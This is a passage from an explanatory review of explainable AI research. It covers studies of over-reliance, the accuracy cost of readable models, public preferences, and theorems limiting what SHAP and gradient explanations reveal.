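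The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, but they followed a familiar pattern. People who saw an explanation of the verdict used the verdict slightly more often, whether it was right or wrong. Easy access to the documents may have limited the effect. Nearly everybody opened at least one, and participants said they had used the evidence in 68% of their decisions, more than any other source. But people seemed to read less when they had an explanation. Among participants without one, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups.

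In a study included in Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who reported more trust in the AI used its explanations more often (a correlation of 0.26) and the evidence less often (−0.29). One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed", which suggests that distrust led people to use the evidence, rather than the evidence reducing their trust. Both correlations are small, and account for 7% and 8% of the variation.

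The study's figures on trust and reliance need more caution. Warren and colleagues report that, overall, people who trusted the AI more followed it more often, with a correlation of 0.43. But they also report a negative correlation within each of the three groups. Since the groups did not differ significantly in trust or in how often they followed the AI, the two results are unlikely to both be right.

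Sources can mislead people too. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants opened a source only 22–28% of the time, and the researchers had chosen good sources beforehand. People may have been responding to the reputation of a website they never visited, which would make an unread citation much like a placebic explanation. According to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), citations can raise trust even when they give an answer little support.

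Explaining how language models work in general seems to have little effect on trust. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) reports an experiment in which such an explanation did not significantly change trust among people looking for health information. The result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and a second test narrowly met it, so there may be a small effect.

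### When explanations do help

Fok (2023) accounts for these mixed results in *In Search of Verifiability* by arguing that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person check whether the answer is correct. Whether it describes the model's reasoning matters much less. People can check the factors of 8,633 and the refused applicant's supposed debt of $400,000 for themselves, but a highlighted patch on a chest scan doesn't show a radiologist whether the patch is cancer. Fok thinks most tasks are more like the scan, so no method of explanation will help much with them.

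People must also want to check. Vasconcelos and Jörke (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort against what they stand to gain, and that explanations reduce over-reliance when the balance is right. They tested this with mazes, in which a simulated AI helped participants find the exit. In simplified form, checking is worthwhile if:

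chance that the AI is wrong × gain from catching the mistake > cost of checking

If the AI is wrong 20% of the time and a correct answer earns $1, checking is worth up to 20 cents. A participant who values the effort of solving the maze herself at 30 cents will accept the AI's answer. If the AI draws its route, she only has to look for places where the line crosses a wall. That might cost her 5 cents of effort, so she checks.

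By the same formula, if the AI improves until it is wrong only 2% of the time, checking is worth 2 cents, and she will stop looking even at the drawn route. Better systems may therefore get less scrutiny from their users. Mistakes do more harm in a hospital, but most of that harm falls on the patient rather than on the doctor who has to do the checking.

Skilled people with a reason to care can be better at judging which AI answers to trust. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams with 16 AI agents. On some questions, the players agreed on their own answer, saw two AI answers with explanations, and then made a final choice. The teams did better than either the people or the AI alone. The players failed to adopt a correct AI answer in 3.9% of cases and gave up their own correct answer for a wrong one in 1.7%.

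Explanations that cited specific clues in the question helped players abandon wrong answers 12% more often. A player can easily check such an explanation by comparing the clue with what she already knows. But the agents chose their own explanations, so the better ones may have come from better agents. Players also tended to trust explanations that contained quotations or superficially resembled the question, although coherent reasoning was a better sign that the AI was right.

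The trivia games asked people to commit to an answer before they saw the AI's, which is one form of cognitive forcing. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* reports that such methods may reduce over-reliance but take more effort. They could also make people too stubborn. When one of the two AI agents agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team rejected the other agent's correct answer 64.5% of the time.

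### An experiment that could settle it

A decisive experiment would have professionals, such as radiologists, judge real cases with known answers. The AI would be about as accurate as they are, so they could not succeed just by agreeing with it. Everyone would see the AI's answer and confidence. Researchers would randomly assign each participant to receive nothing more, a placebo explanation with no real information, a persuasive argument written without access to the model, an explanation known to be faithful to the model's reasoning, or evidence they could check themselves.

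The main result would be how often each group accepted and rejected right and wrong answers, as in the loan officer's table. A good explanation should reduce the number of wrong answers people accept by more than it increases the number of right answers they reject. If a faithful explanation did no better than the persuasive argument, its faithfulness would not explain any benefit. Halfway through, the researchers could secretly make the model worse at certain kinds of scan, as Jacovi and colleagues suggest for measuring warranted trust. Radiologists with good explanations should then start sooner than those in the other groups to trust the model less on those scans.

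Such an experiment would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 36% to 30% in the share of wrong answers that people accept, researchers need about 960 wrong answers in each group. If the AI is wrong one time in ten, they need about 9,600 decisions per group, and more in practice because decisions by the same person tend to be alike. Researchers can save money by using an AI that is wrong half the time, as Warren and colleagues did, but people who see an AI fail that often may watch it more closely than a radiologist whose system is rarely wrong.

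## How large is the accuracy cost, and what do people choose?

Since explanations of opaque models often fail to help people spot mistakes, a bank or hospital may prefer a model its staff can understand directly. Researchers have tried to measure how much accuracy they would lose by doing so, and have asked members of the public whether they would accept that loss.

### Readable and opaque models on the same tables

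Most comparisons use tabular data, such as medical records or lists of house sales. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which Johansson and colleagues compared random forests with Chipper, a program that produces a list of rules, on 16 bio-pharmaceutical tasks. On average, the rules trailed the random forests by less than five percentage points in accuracy and less than 0.1 in AUC.

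To see how AUC works, suppose two sick patients get risk scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy patients get 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a sick patient with a healthy one. The sick patient has the higher score in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83.

A gap of less than 0.1 could still be large. In the pneumonia project, the best neural network led logistic regression by 0.089 on the smaller data set, which most people would call a wide lead. A five-point drop in accuracy would mean 500 more mistakes in 10,000 cases.

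AUC can also overstate how useful a model is. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey that Rudin co-wrote, warns that this has happened with opaque models that help fertility clinics choose embryos. A model can get a high AUC by separating hopeless embryos from promising ones, but the clinic needs help choosing among the promising ones.

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, measured the accuracy gap on two policy problems. One was to identify Portuguese students likely to fail, so that their school could offer tutoring. The other was to identify houses in King County, Washington, worth at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could inspect them. The researchers assumed that officials could deal with only a quarter of the students or houses, so they measured precision in the top quarter as well as overall accuracy. For the houses, this precision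 is the share of the model's top-ranked 25% that were worth at least $645,000.

| | Best opaque model | Best readable model |
|---|---|---|
| Students, accuracy | 89% | 88% |
| Students, precision in top quarter | 77% | 77% |
| Houses, accuracy | 89% | 88% |
| Houses, precision in top quarter | 85% | 78% |

The differences in overall accuracy were less than one percentage point before rounding, but the opaque model was seven points more precise at picking out expensive houses. If assessors visited 1,000 of the houses each model ranked highest, about 850 of the opaque model's picks would be expensive, compared with about 780 of the readable model's.

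*Interpretable Machine Learning* argues that there is no scientific evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability once we consider the whole process of turning data into knowledge. In the housing project, Bell and colleagues changed the data before the final comparison. The first models relied most on zip codes, but the team removed these, partly because users would not know the areas and partly because zip codes are closely related to race. Removing them may well have made every model less accurate, but the table does not include that loss as an effect of readability. The team also deleted ten records that looked like errors, including a house with 33 bedrooms.

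### Which readable model?

Comparing a complex model with a weak readable one makes the accuracy cost look larger than it is. Rudin points out that anyone can create an artificial trade-off by removing parts of a complex model until it gets worse.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, January 2026), a benchmark of 16 interpretable methods on 216 real data sets, gives a better idea of which readable models to use. It compares the methods only with one another, so it does not measure the accuracy gap between readable and opaque models.

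On the 137 data sets that involved predicting a quantity, the best method was the explainable boosting machine, a close relative of the additive model that exposed the asthma pattern. Symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, was close behind. Ordinary linear regression was near the bottom. Researchers who used linear regression as their only readable model could therefore attribute a loss of accuracy to readability when a better readable model would have avoided it.

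The other 79 data sets involved yes-or-no predictions, like most of the decisions people worry about. Explainable boosting machines had a slight lead, but most of the other methods performed about equally well. Billa and colleagues could not reliably use features of the data, such as its size, to predict which method would do best, so a bank would have to try several.

They also describe an "interpretability tax" in training time. A method that searches for the smallest accurate decision tree produced much smaller trees than the usual method, with nearly the same accuracy, but took about 100 times as long. However, the researchers limited each final training run to five minutes on a single processor core, so most organisations could easily spare the time.

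### Deep networks on tables, images and text

The opaque models in these comparisons were mostly combinations of decision trees, but deep networks have recently become competitive on tabular data too. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) describes networks that learn from huge numbers of artificial data sets and can then make predictions about a new table without further training. One of them, TabPFN-2.5, is also opaque, but it can handle 50,000 rows and matches complex combinations of models tuned for four hours.

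Miftachov and colleagues changed the last stage of such a network so that each prediction is a weighted average of known outcomes. For a loan applicant, the network might give weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three past borrowers. If the first and third repaid and the second did not, the applicant's predicted chance of repaying is 0.5 + 0.2, or 70%. A loan officer can look up all three borrowers. On 55 data sets, this version performed about as well as existing networks of the same kind.

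As with prototype networks, the loan officer cannot tell why the network rates these borrowers as similar to the applicant. The weights may also be spread over thousands of borrowers. A developer can concentrate them on fewer borrowers, but Miftachov and colleagues describe a trade-off between accuracy and ease of inspection.

No large study compares networks like TabPFN-2.5 with the best additive models on the same tables. The gap may be similar to the one between combinations of trees and additive models, since TabPFN-2.5 performs about as well as those combinations. Additive models would then lose almost no accuracy on some tables and several points on others.

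Readable models compare best with opaque ones on tabular data. Rudin calls a smooth trade-off between accuracy and readability "atypical in data science applications with meaningful features", but she accepts that deep networks lead on images and language. The closest thing to a readable language model is one like Steerling-8B, which is itself mostly an opaque network. Nobody can yet calculate how much accuracy a fully readable chatbot would lose, because none exists.

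### Counting rules or testing readers

To measure a trade-off, researchers need a score for explainability as well as one for accuracy. Breiman's grades and DARPA's chart both relied on expert opinion. Billa and colleagues instead counted the weights in a linear model and the nodes in a tree. They didn't compare trees with linear models, because ten nodes are not obviously easier or harder to understand than ten weights. They also mention an earlier study by Kruschel and colleagues whose criteria ranked decision trees low on interpretability, although experts usually put them near the top.

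A short rule can be hard to understand if it uses unfamiliar terms, such as the name of a liver enzyme. *Improving Explanations* therefore had people rate how well they understood each feature in two data sets, one about phone customers and one about smokers. The researchers selected the ten most useful features for prediction and kept the five that people understood best. They report that the models remained accurate, but they had not yet tested the explanations on users.

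Bell and colleagues tested 168 people who worked in schools on the student problem and 168 people from the property industry on the housing problem. Each person saw one opaque model, a random forest, and one readable model, either a decision tree or a linear formula. Everyone got a list of the features that mattered most to the model overall. For the readable model, they also saw the tree or formula itself. Some people also saw a feature attribution for the forest, produced by a popular method called SHAP.

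Participants tried to predict the model's output for one student or house, then name the feature that most influenced the model. On average, they did about as well with the forest as with the readable models, and they found the readable models more confusing. Many people who saw a decision tree assumed that the question at the top was the most important, even when it was not. Bell and colleagues concluded that there was no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability.

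That conclusion is too strong for three reasons. The forest that participants saw had a precision of 78%, the same as the decision tree's, and a different opaque model had the seven-point lead on houses. Each person also did each task only once per model, so the study could have missed moderate differences. Finally, people can often predict what an accurate model will do without knowing anything about it. Anyone might guess, for example, that a model will predict another failure for a student who has already failed several times. Reading the model is most useful when it does something strange, such as treating asthma as protective, and a handful of random students or houses may not include such a case.

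In the apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people predicted a model's output better when they could see its weights, but only if the model had just two features. A readable model can help, but researchers should not assume that it does just because of its type. Breiman gave decision trees his top grade for interpretability, but when Bell and colleagues asked people about the most important feature, they did worst with the tree.

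### What two citizens' juries chose

Even if the cost is often small, it matters whether people would pay it. In February 2019, researchers held two citizens' juries, in Manchester and Coventry. Each brought together 18 members of the public for five days to hear from experts and discuss the issue. van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, report the results. For each of four uses of AI, the jurors chose one of three systems:

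- System A followed rules written with the help of experts. It was less accurate than a human expert but could explain its reasoning from start to finish.
- System B was a random forest that was as accurate as a human expert. It could give the factors that mattered but not how they mattered.
- System C was a deep network that was more accurate than a human expert but gave no explanation.

The organisers chose these accuracy levels to give the jurors a clear choice, not by measuring real systems, and they assumed that a trade-off existed. The jurors considered systems for diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, selecting job applicants and judging whether somebody might reoffend.

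| System chosen | Stroke | Kidney transplant | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (full explanation) | 0% | 3% | 19% | 42% |
| B (partial explanation) | 14% | 6% | 56% | 36% |
| C (most accurate) | 86% | 92% | 25% | 22% |

Each of the 36 jurors accounts for almost three percentage points, but the difference between medicine and the other uses is too large to be due to who happened to take part. The two juries also agreed closely on everything except recruitment, where the Manchester jurors split evenly among the systems and 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose B.

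In the medical cases, jurors focused mainly on saving lives and not wasting kidneys. One compared a transplant match to winning the lottery, where people want to know that they have won and don't care about the order of the balls. Jurors also noted that doctors don't usually explain how they diagnosed a stroke. For recruitment, they thought accuracy mattered less because there may be no single best person for a job, and they thought feedback could help a rejected applicant do better next time. In the criminal justice case, they wanted explanations so that people could challenge biased decisions and offenders would know what to work on.

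The witnesses may have influenced these votes. For the medical cases, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a worker who supported stroke survivors. For the other two, they heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems rather than be assessed by them. A rejected job applicant might have made an even stronger case for explanations.

Van der Veer and colleagues argue against giving everyone a right to an explanation of every AI decision. They contrast their results with a survey of 170 doctors, 88% of whom preferred explainable AI. The doctors in that survey did not have to give up any accuracy for explanations, so their answers do not contradict the jurors'.

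### Two surveys that seem to disagree

People who had not spent a week studying the subject have answered similar questions in larger surveys. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the US and UK. When explanations involved no trade-off, people wanted them, especially for high-stakes decisions. Of 20 uses of AI, they wanted explanations most for parole decisions and least for organising photographs.

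Study 3A tested whether greater accuracy makes explanations seem less necessary. In it, 261 people rated how important it was for an AI to be explainable if it was 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% accurate. The ratings fell slightly as accuracy rose, but averaged at least 3.72 out of 5 at every level.

In Study 3B, 112 participants moved a slider between an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. They did this for five uses, including allocating vaccines, hiring, and giving standby passengers seats on a flight. On average, they favored accuracy, and more strongly when the stakes were high or resources were scarce. People were therefore most willing to give up explanations in the situations where they had valued them most in the earlier studies. Presumably, both explanations and accuracy matter more when the stakes are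 high, but the importance of accuracy rises faster.

Study 3C repeated this with 1,344 people representative of the US population by age, gender and race. Each person saw only one combination of stakes and scarcity. On average, people again favored accuracy, but the stakes now had an extremely small effect.

These preferences were mild. In both studies, the average answer was about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, so many answers probably fell on the explainable side. The slider also presented an odd choice, since an AI that is not accurate at all is useless, and it didn't measure how many points of accuracy a person would give up for an explanation. Nussberger and colleagues add that they defined accuracy in terms of making fewer mistakes, which may have made it more attractive.

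Ploug, Sundby and colleagues seem to have found the opposite in *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021). They asked 1,027 Danish adults to choose between imaginary hospital systems that differed in six ways, and calculated how much each difference affected the choices. Whether a doctor had final responsibility accounted for 46.8% of the total weight, explanation 27.3%, testing for discrimination 14.8% and performance only 6.6%.

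The survey gives each option a score, and a system's scores add up to its overall appeal:

| System | Explanation | Performance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains as well as a doctor, performs equally well | +1.11 | −0.32 | +0.79 |
| No explanation, performs significantly better | −0.84 | +0.27 | −0.57 |

In the standard model for such surveys, the chance of choosing the first system over the second is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−d), where d is the difference between their totals. Here d is 1.36, so somebody with these average scores would choose the explainable system about 80% of the time. The closest comparison in the juries is between systems B and C. For strokes, 31 jurors chose the more accurate system and five chose the one that gave a partial explanation.

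Ploug and colleagues offered no system that performed worse than a doctor, and they say this probably reduced the weight participants gave to performance. But this cannot explain much of the difference between their results and those of the juries. The jurors were offered a system that was worse than an expert, but it received only one of their 72 votes in the two medical cases. So nearly all of them, like Ploug's participants, were choosing between a system that matched experts and one that beat them.

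The two groups were offered different explanations, however. The Danish respondents could choose an explanation as good as a doctor's, while system B could only list the factors that mattered. The jurors also had days to consider what better accuracy would mean for patients. The Danes made 12 quick choices between descriptions such as "somewhat better" and "significantly better", which may not have made them think of lives saved. Ploug and colleagues used these descriptions instead of percentages, which people can find hard to understand.

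People who work with machines may also weigh performance and explainability differently from patients. Ploug and colleagues cite a study of industry experts choosing AI to help maintain aircraft turbines, in which performance had a weight of 61% and explainability 20%.

### Does opacity cause the distrust?

Many jurors chose system C for strokes and kidneys even though it was opaque. Their votes are good evidence that opacity alone does not make people distrust a system, at least in medicine.

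But the organisers had told the jurors how accurate each system was, so the jurors had no reason to doubt it. A patient in a real hospital has to trust a reported accuracy score, which may come from a hidden shortcut. Although the jurors accepted opacity, it could still make people doubt the accuracy of a real system.

Some jurors in the criminal justice case did seem to have such doubts. One did not believe AI could judge something as abstract as a person's potential to reoffend. Another thought accuracy mattered less because the data were so subjective. When people disagree about the right answer, they care less about a promise of accuracy and more about being able to challenge the reasons.

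The Danish survey suggests that people care even more about who is responsible. This fits Quinnipiac's finding that most Americans would want a human to read their scan as well as an AI, even if the AI were more accurate. Opacity may add to this concern by giving officials an excuse. Nussberger and colleagues mention a Covid-19 vaccination scheme that put administrators ahead of frontline health workers. Officials blamed a "very complex algorithm", but it was a fairly simple formula that people had written by hand. People had good reason to distrust the scheme, but not because the algorithm was impossible to understand.

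### Getting a better estimate of the cost

To measure how much accuracy readable models lose on tabular data, researchers could give the same data to teams using networks like TabPFN-2.5, combinations of trees, explainable boosting machines and small optimised trees. Each team would have equal time to tune its models and correct the data, since Rudin argues that readable models help most at that stage. The final test should use cases from later years or other places, so that shortcuts don't inflate the accuracy scores. It should also measure the errors that matter for the decision. For example, if assessors have time to visit only some houses, the test should count how many of the houses a model selects are worth visiting.

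Researchers would need about 7,800 test cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference in accuracy between two models that disagree on 10% of cases. Bell and colleagues had records for only 1,044 students, where one point is about ten students. For images and language, researchers could train pairs of models that are identical except for a readable stage, as the developers of Steerling-8B did, and check whether the accuracy gap changes as the models grow.

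Researchers could measure how much accuracy people would give up for a readable model by having them choose between an opaque model and a readable one that makes one, two, five or ten more mistakes per 100 cases. Half of the participants would learn that independent testers had confirmed both models' accuracy, and the other half would have only the seller's claims. If people in the second group would give up much more accuracy, they probably want explanations largely to check those claims, and better testing could meet much of that need. If both groups would give up about the same amount, people would seem to want explanations for other reasons, such as being able to challenge a decision, and better testing would not satisfy them.

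## Can an explanation of a complex model be true to it?

A bank that uses an opaque network can still give a refused applicant a post-hoc explanation, but she can use it to check the decision only if it is true to the network. Several popular methods can produce a correctly calculated explanation from which she could infer almost nothing about how the network behaves.

### How gradient explanations and SHAP work

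A gradient explanation gives the rate at which a model's output changes with each input. In the toy loan network, the refused applicant has an income of 3 and debts of 4 (in tens of thousands of dollars) and a score of −6. Each extra unit of income would raise her score by 4 and each extra unit of debt would lower it by 5, so her gradient is (4, −5). Multiplying each rate by the matching input gives the simple attribution described at the start, +12 for income and −20 for debts. For an image, the inputs are pixels, and a program can display their rates as a saliency map.

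SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, compares the applicant with one or more reference cases. It adapts a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings according to what each player contributed. Here the players are the inputs. Let v(J) be the model's average output when the inputs in a set J have the applicant's values and the others have the reference values. With d inputs, the score of input j is:

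sum, over every set J that leaves out j, of [|J|! × (d − |J| − 1)! ÷ d!] × [v(J and j) − v(J)]

|J| is the number of inputs in J, and 3! means 3 × 2 × 1, with 0! equal to 1. The last bracket is the change in output when the applicant's value of j replaces the reference value. That change can depend on which inputs have already switched to her values, so SHAP averages it over every order in which they could switch. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in J come before j.

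With two inputs there are only two orders, and each counts for half. Suppose the bank's reference applicant has an income of 4 and debts of 1.

| Values taken from the refused applicant | Income | Debts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Income | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Debts | 4 | 4 | −2 |
| Both | 3 | 4 | −6 |

Changing income first lowers the score by 2, from 5 to 3. Changing it after debts lowers the score by 4, from −2 to −6. The SHAP score for income is the average of these changes, −3. Changing debts lowers the score by 7 if done first and by 9 if done after income, so the SHAP score for debts is −8. The two SHAP scores add up to −11, the difference between the two applicants' scores. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one method of this additive type has a certain set of desirable properties.

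The simple attribution gave income +12 and SHAP gives it −3, though both calculations are correct. The simple attribution multiplies the effect of a small raise by the applicant's income, while SHAP measures the effect of her income being lower than the reference applicant's. SHAP would also have given income +2.5, for the same network and the same refusal, if the bank had chosen a reference applicant with an income of 2 and debts of 1. An applicant who receives only the number cannot tell what it means for her.

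### Early tests of explanation methods

Researchers found practical reasons to doubt such methods before they had theorems about them. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues took a network that recognised objects in photographs and replaced its weights with random numbers, one block of layers at a time. This destroys what the network has learned, so an explanation that depends on that learning should change.

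Maps made from plain gradients changed, but maps from Guided Backpropagation hardly changed even when every weight was random. Guided Backpropagation works backwards through the network like a gradient but discards negative values. Two methods that multiply gradients by the input fell in between. The signs of their scores became unrelated to the original ones almost at once, but a person could still make out the bird in the photograph because the calculation included the photograph.

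Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. Its output looked very similar to some of the saliency maps. A saliency map that neatly outlines a bird can therefore convince people that the network used the bird to reach its answer, even though the outline is not evidence of that.

Later researchers qualified these results. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome depends on the images. When each picture contained two objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted that object and passed the test. According to *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), the outcome also depends on how researchers randomise the weights. Failing such a test is a reason to distrust a method on similar tasks, but not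 necessarily on others.

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when people apply several explanation methods to the same model output. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 had run into disagreements between methods. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against refusal in another.

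The researchers then compared six methods on four data sets. For one, they trained a neural network on COMPAS records with seven features. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the feature rankings were negatively correlated for multiple defendants, so features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. The methods disagreed more on news articles, where every word is a feature. On images, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely when they scored patches of an image (a rank correlation of 0.90), but two gradient methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

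When Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to people who worked with machine learning, in 86% of responses the participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they had no way to decide. This is not surprising, because researchers rarely define what explanations should achieve. Some of the disagreement is harmless, since methods that address different questions should give different results, but it does harm when users mistake those results for competing answers to the same question.

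Developers can train a network so that explanation methods disagree less about it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes a way to do this that lets developers choose how much agreement they want. That would spare users some confusion, but two methods can agree and both be misleading.

### What an explanation rules out

The early tests compared explanations with each other or with those of a broken network. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask instead how much a single explanation tells a person about the model. They treat the model as an unknown function and narrow down the possibilities in stages:

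1. Start with every function the model could be, given what the person already knows about it.
2. Keep the functions that give the model's output for the case in question. The paper calls this set F_predict.
3. Of those, keep the functions that would also receive the same explanation. This smaller set is F_explain.

Faithfulness is not enough, because an explanation adds nothing if the two sets are identical. For example, a bank that explained a score of −6 by repeating the score would be perfectly faithful to its network but would not rule out any functions.

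An explanation must also do more than exclude a few functions. Günther and colleagues imagine drawing a random sample of other cases and listing every combination of outputs that the remaining functions could give for them. An explanation is *informative* if, for large enough samples, there is some chance that F_explain allows fewer combinations than F_predict. An uninformative explanation rules out none of the combinations that were possible before it, for practically any finite sample.

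Suppose a model has one input, and a person learns that its output at 0 is 0 and its slope there is 1. If she already knows that the model is a straight line, it must be f(x) = x, and she can work out every other output. If she knows only that it has a slope everywhere, it could also be g(x) = x + cx² for any number c. The slope of g is 1 + 2cx, which is 1 at x = 0 whatever c is.

| Function | Output at 0 | Slope at 0 | Output at 2 |
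|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| x + 10x² | 0 | 1 | 42 |
| x − 10x² | 0 | 1 | −38 |
| 0.001 × sin(1000x) | 0 | 1 | Within 0.001 of 0 |

She can't rule out any output at 2, because setting c to (y − 2) ÷ 4 gives an output of y there. By adding higher powers of x, she could make the curve pass through any finite number of other points. The slope is therefore uninformative. A limit on steepness would not help. The function in the last row is never steeper than 1, but it wiggles so fast that it stays almost flat overall.

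A limit on curvature does help. If the slope never changes by more than β for each unit of x, then:

x − βx²/2 ≤ g(x) ≤ x + βx²/2

The slope of x + cx² changes at a constant rate of 2c, so c must now be between −β/2 and β/2. With β = 0.2, the output at 2 must be between 1.6 and 2.4. Suppose she also knew that the slope was never steeper than 5. Before she learned the slope at 0, the output at 2 could have been anything from −10 to 10, so the explanation has narrowed the range a great deal. It is less useful further away, since the output at 10 could be anything from 0 to 20.

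### Results for four kinds of explanation

Günther and colleagues prove similar results for SHAP, anchors and counterfactual explanations. An anchor is a rule that covers the case being explained, together with how often the model gives the same answer when the rule holds, such as "if debts are above $35,000, the model refuses 95% of the time".

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
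|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All smooth functions, even with limited steepness | Functions with limited steepness and curvature |
| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor | Trees of any depth, if the rule has exceptions | Trees of limited depth, or rules without exceptions |
| Counterfactual | Trees of any depth and all continuous functions, if a smaller change might exist | Trees of limited depth, or changes known to be the smallest |

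The result for SHAP is the least obvious, because SHAP uses the model's outputs for many cases besides the applicant's. But her scores depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for cases that match her exactly on at least one input. If inputs can take any value, such as an income recorded to the last fraction of a cent, a random sample will almost never include such a case. A deep enough tree can then give the sampled cases any outputs and adjust its outputs elsewhere to keep the average the same.

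This holds even for additive models, if each term can be arbitrarily complicated. An additive model can be drawn as one graph per input, and a SHAP explanation gives one point on each graph, measured from that graph's average. A doctor who saw only those points would have no guarantee about the rest of the graphs. Caruana and his colleagues spotted the asthma problem because they could see each graph in full.

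If a counterfactual is guaranteed to give the smallest change that would have got an applicant approved, she knows that the network would also refuse anyone who differs from her by less. In practice, programs search for a small change without proving that it is the smallest, so she learns only how the network treats one other, imaginary applicant.

Collecting more explanations doesn't solve the problem. The negative results hold for any finite number of them, because a flexible enough function can match every explanation and still do anything elsewhere. For anchors, the result holds if the rules don't overlap.

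### How much the theorems prove

The theorems cover only tabular data, and Günther and colleagues leave text and language models to future work. The negative result for SHAP also assumes inputs that vary continuously. Many medical records consist largely of yes-or-no answers, and two patients often share several of them, so the proof does not apply directly.

The definition also requires certainty. Someone who learns that a rule holds for 95% of applicants can make a reasonable prediction about the next one, which would ordinarily count as having learned something. The definition doesn't count it, because all the applicants in her sample might belong to the other 5%. Günther and colleagues accept that people could also rule out functions that are merely improbable, and they leave that version of the theory open.

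The positive results are similarly weak. A SHAP explanation of a decision tree with 30 levels of questions is informative because the tree's depth is limited. But such a tree can have about a billion endpoints, and the proof relies on samples with at least about as many cases as endpoints. Günther and colleagues call informativeness necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation.

The theorems establish that an explanation of one output guarantees nothing about other cases unless the person receiving it also knows something about how complicated the model is. Applicants and doctors are hardly ever given that information.

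### Would more income help?

An applicant may need only one fact about the model's other outputs, such as whether a higher income would raise her score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some popular methods cannot reliably provide even that. Their theorem applies to methods that are both *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if the scores it gives the inputs add up to the gap between the model's output and its average output for the reference cases. It is linear if, when the inputs do not interact, each one gets the score it would get alone. SHAP meets both conditions, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference case to the actual one.

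When a model has only one input, completeness alone determines that input's score. Suppose the reference cases are spread evenly from −1 to 1 and the case to explain is 0. The functions f(x) = x and f(x) = −x both output 0 there and average 0 over the reference cases, so both get a score of 0, even though one rises and the other falls.

This example works only because the case is exactly average, but a more flexible model can produce the same result for any case. Somebody could choose how the model behaves near the applicant, then adjust its outputs far from her until the average produces whatever score they like. Two models could therefore give her the same score for income, even though earning more would help her under one and hurt her under the other.

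The theorem states the result as a limit on any test that uses only the attribution score:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the chance that the test detects a behaviour when the model has it, and specificity is the chance that it correctly reports the behaviour as absent. Each is calculated for the model on which the test does worst by that measure. A coin toss scores 0.5 on both, which already reaches the limit.

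The proof assumes that the input can vary continuously around the case and that some reference cases lie outside that range. It also assumes that the model could be any function in a set rich enough to include functions that combine the behaviour near the case with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Large enough networks made of units like those in the toy loan network can represent such functions. The theorem does not cover linear models because they cannot represent them.

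A trained network might still be easier to explain than the worst possible one, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on five tables of data and three collections of images. They tested whether attribution scores could be used to tell if raising a feature's value would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did well on the images.

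SHAP failed partly because of how the experiment used its scores. Bilodeau and colleagues took a high score as a sign that raising the feature would raise the output. But even in a linear model where more income always helps, SHAP gives a negative income score to anybody with a below-average income. The researchers chose this reading because others had used it in practice, so the experiment is better evidence against that common reading than against SHAP itself. The theorem does not have this weakness, since it covers every way of reading the score.

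*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) adds an impossibility result for much simpler functions, in which a single group of features is correlated. It also gives a positive result for explanations that score groups of features instead of individual features.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. Suppose a model's output never changes faster than its input, and a person wants to know whether changing one feature by up to 5% can shift the output by more than 1%. By their formula, five random trials would detect this at least 92% of the time:

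1 − (1 − 2 × 0.01 ÷ 0.05)⁵ = 1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.92

For ten features at once, such as ten pixels of a watermark, the number rises to roughly 20,000. A computer can easily handle that many, but the total grows exponentially with the number of features, so the method soon becomes impractical for whole images.

### Two analysts, one network

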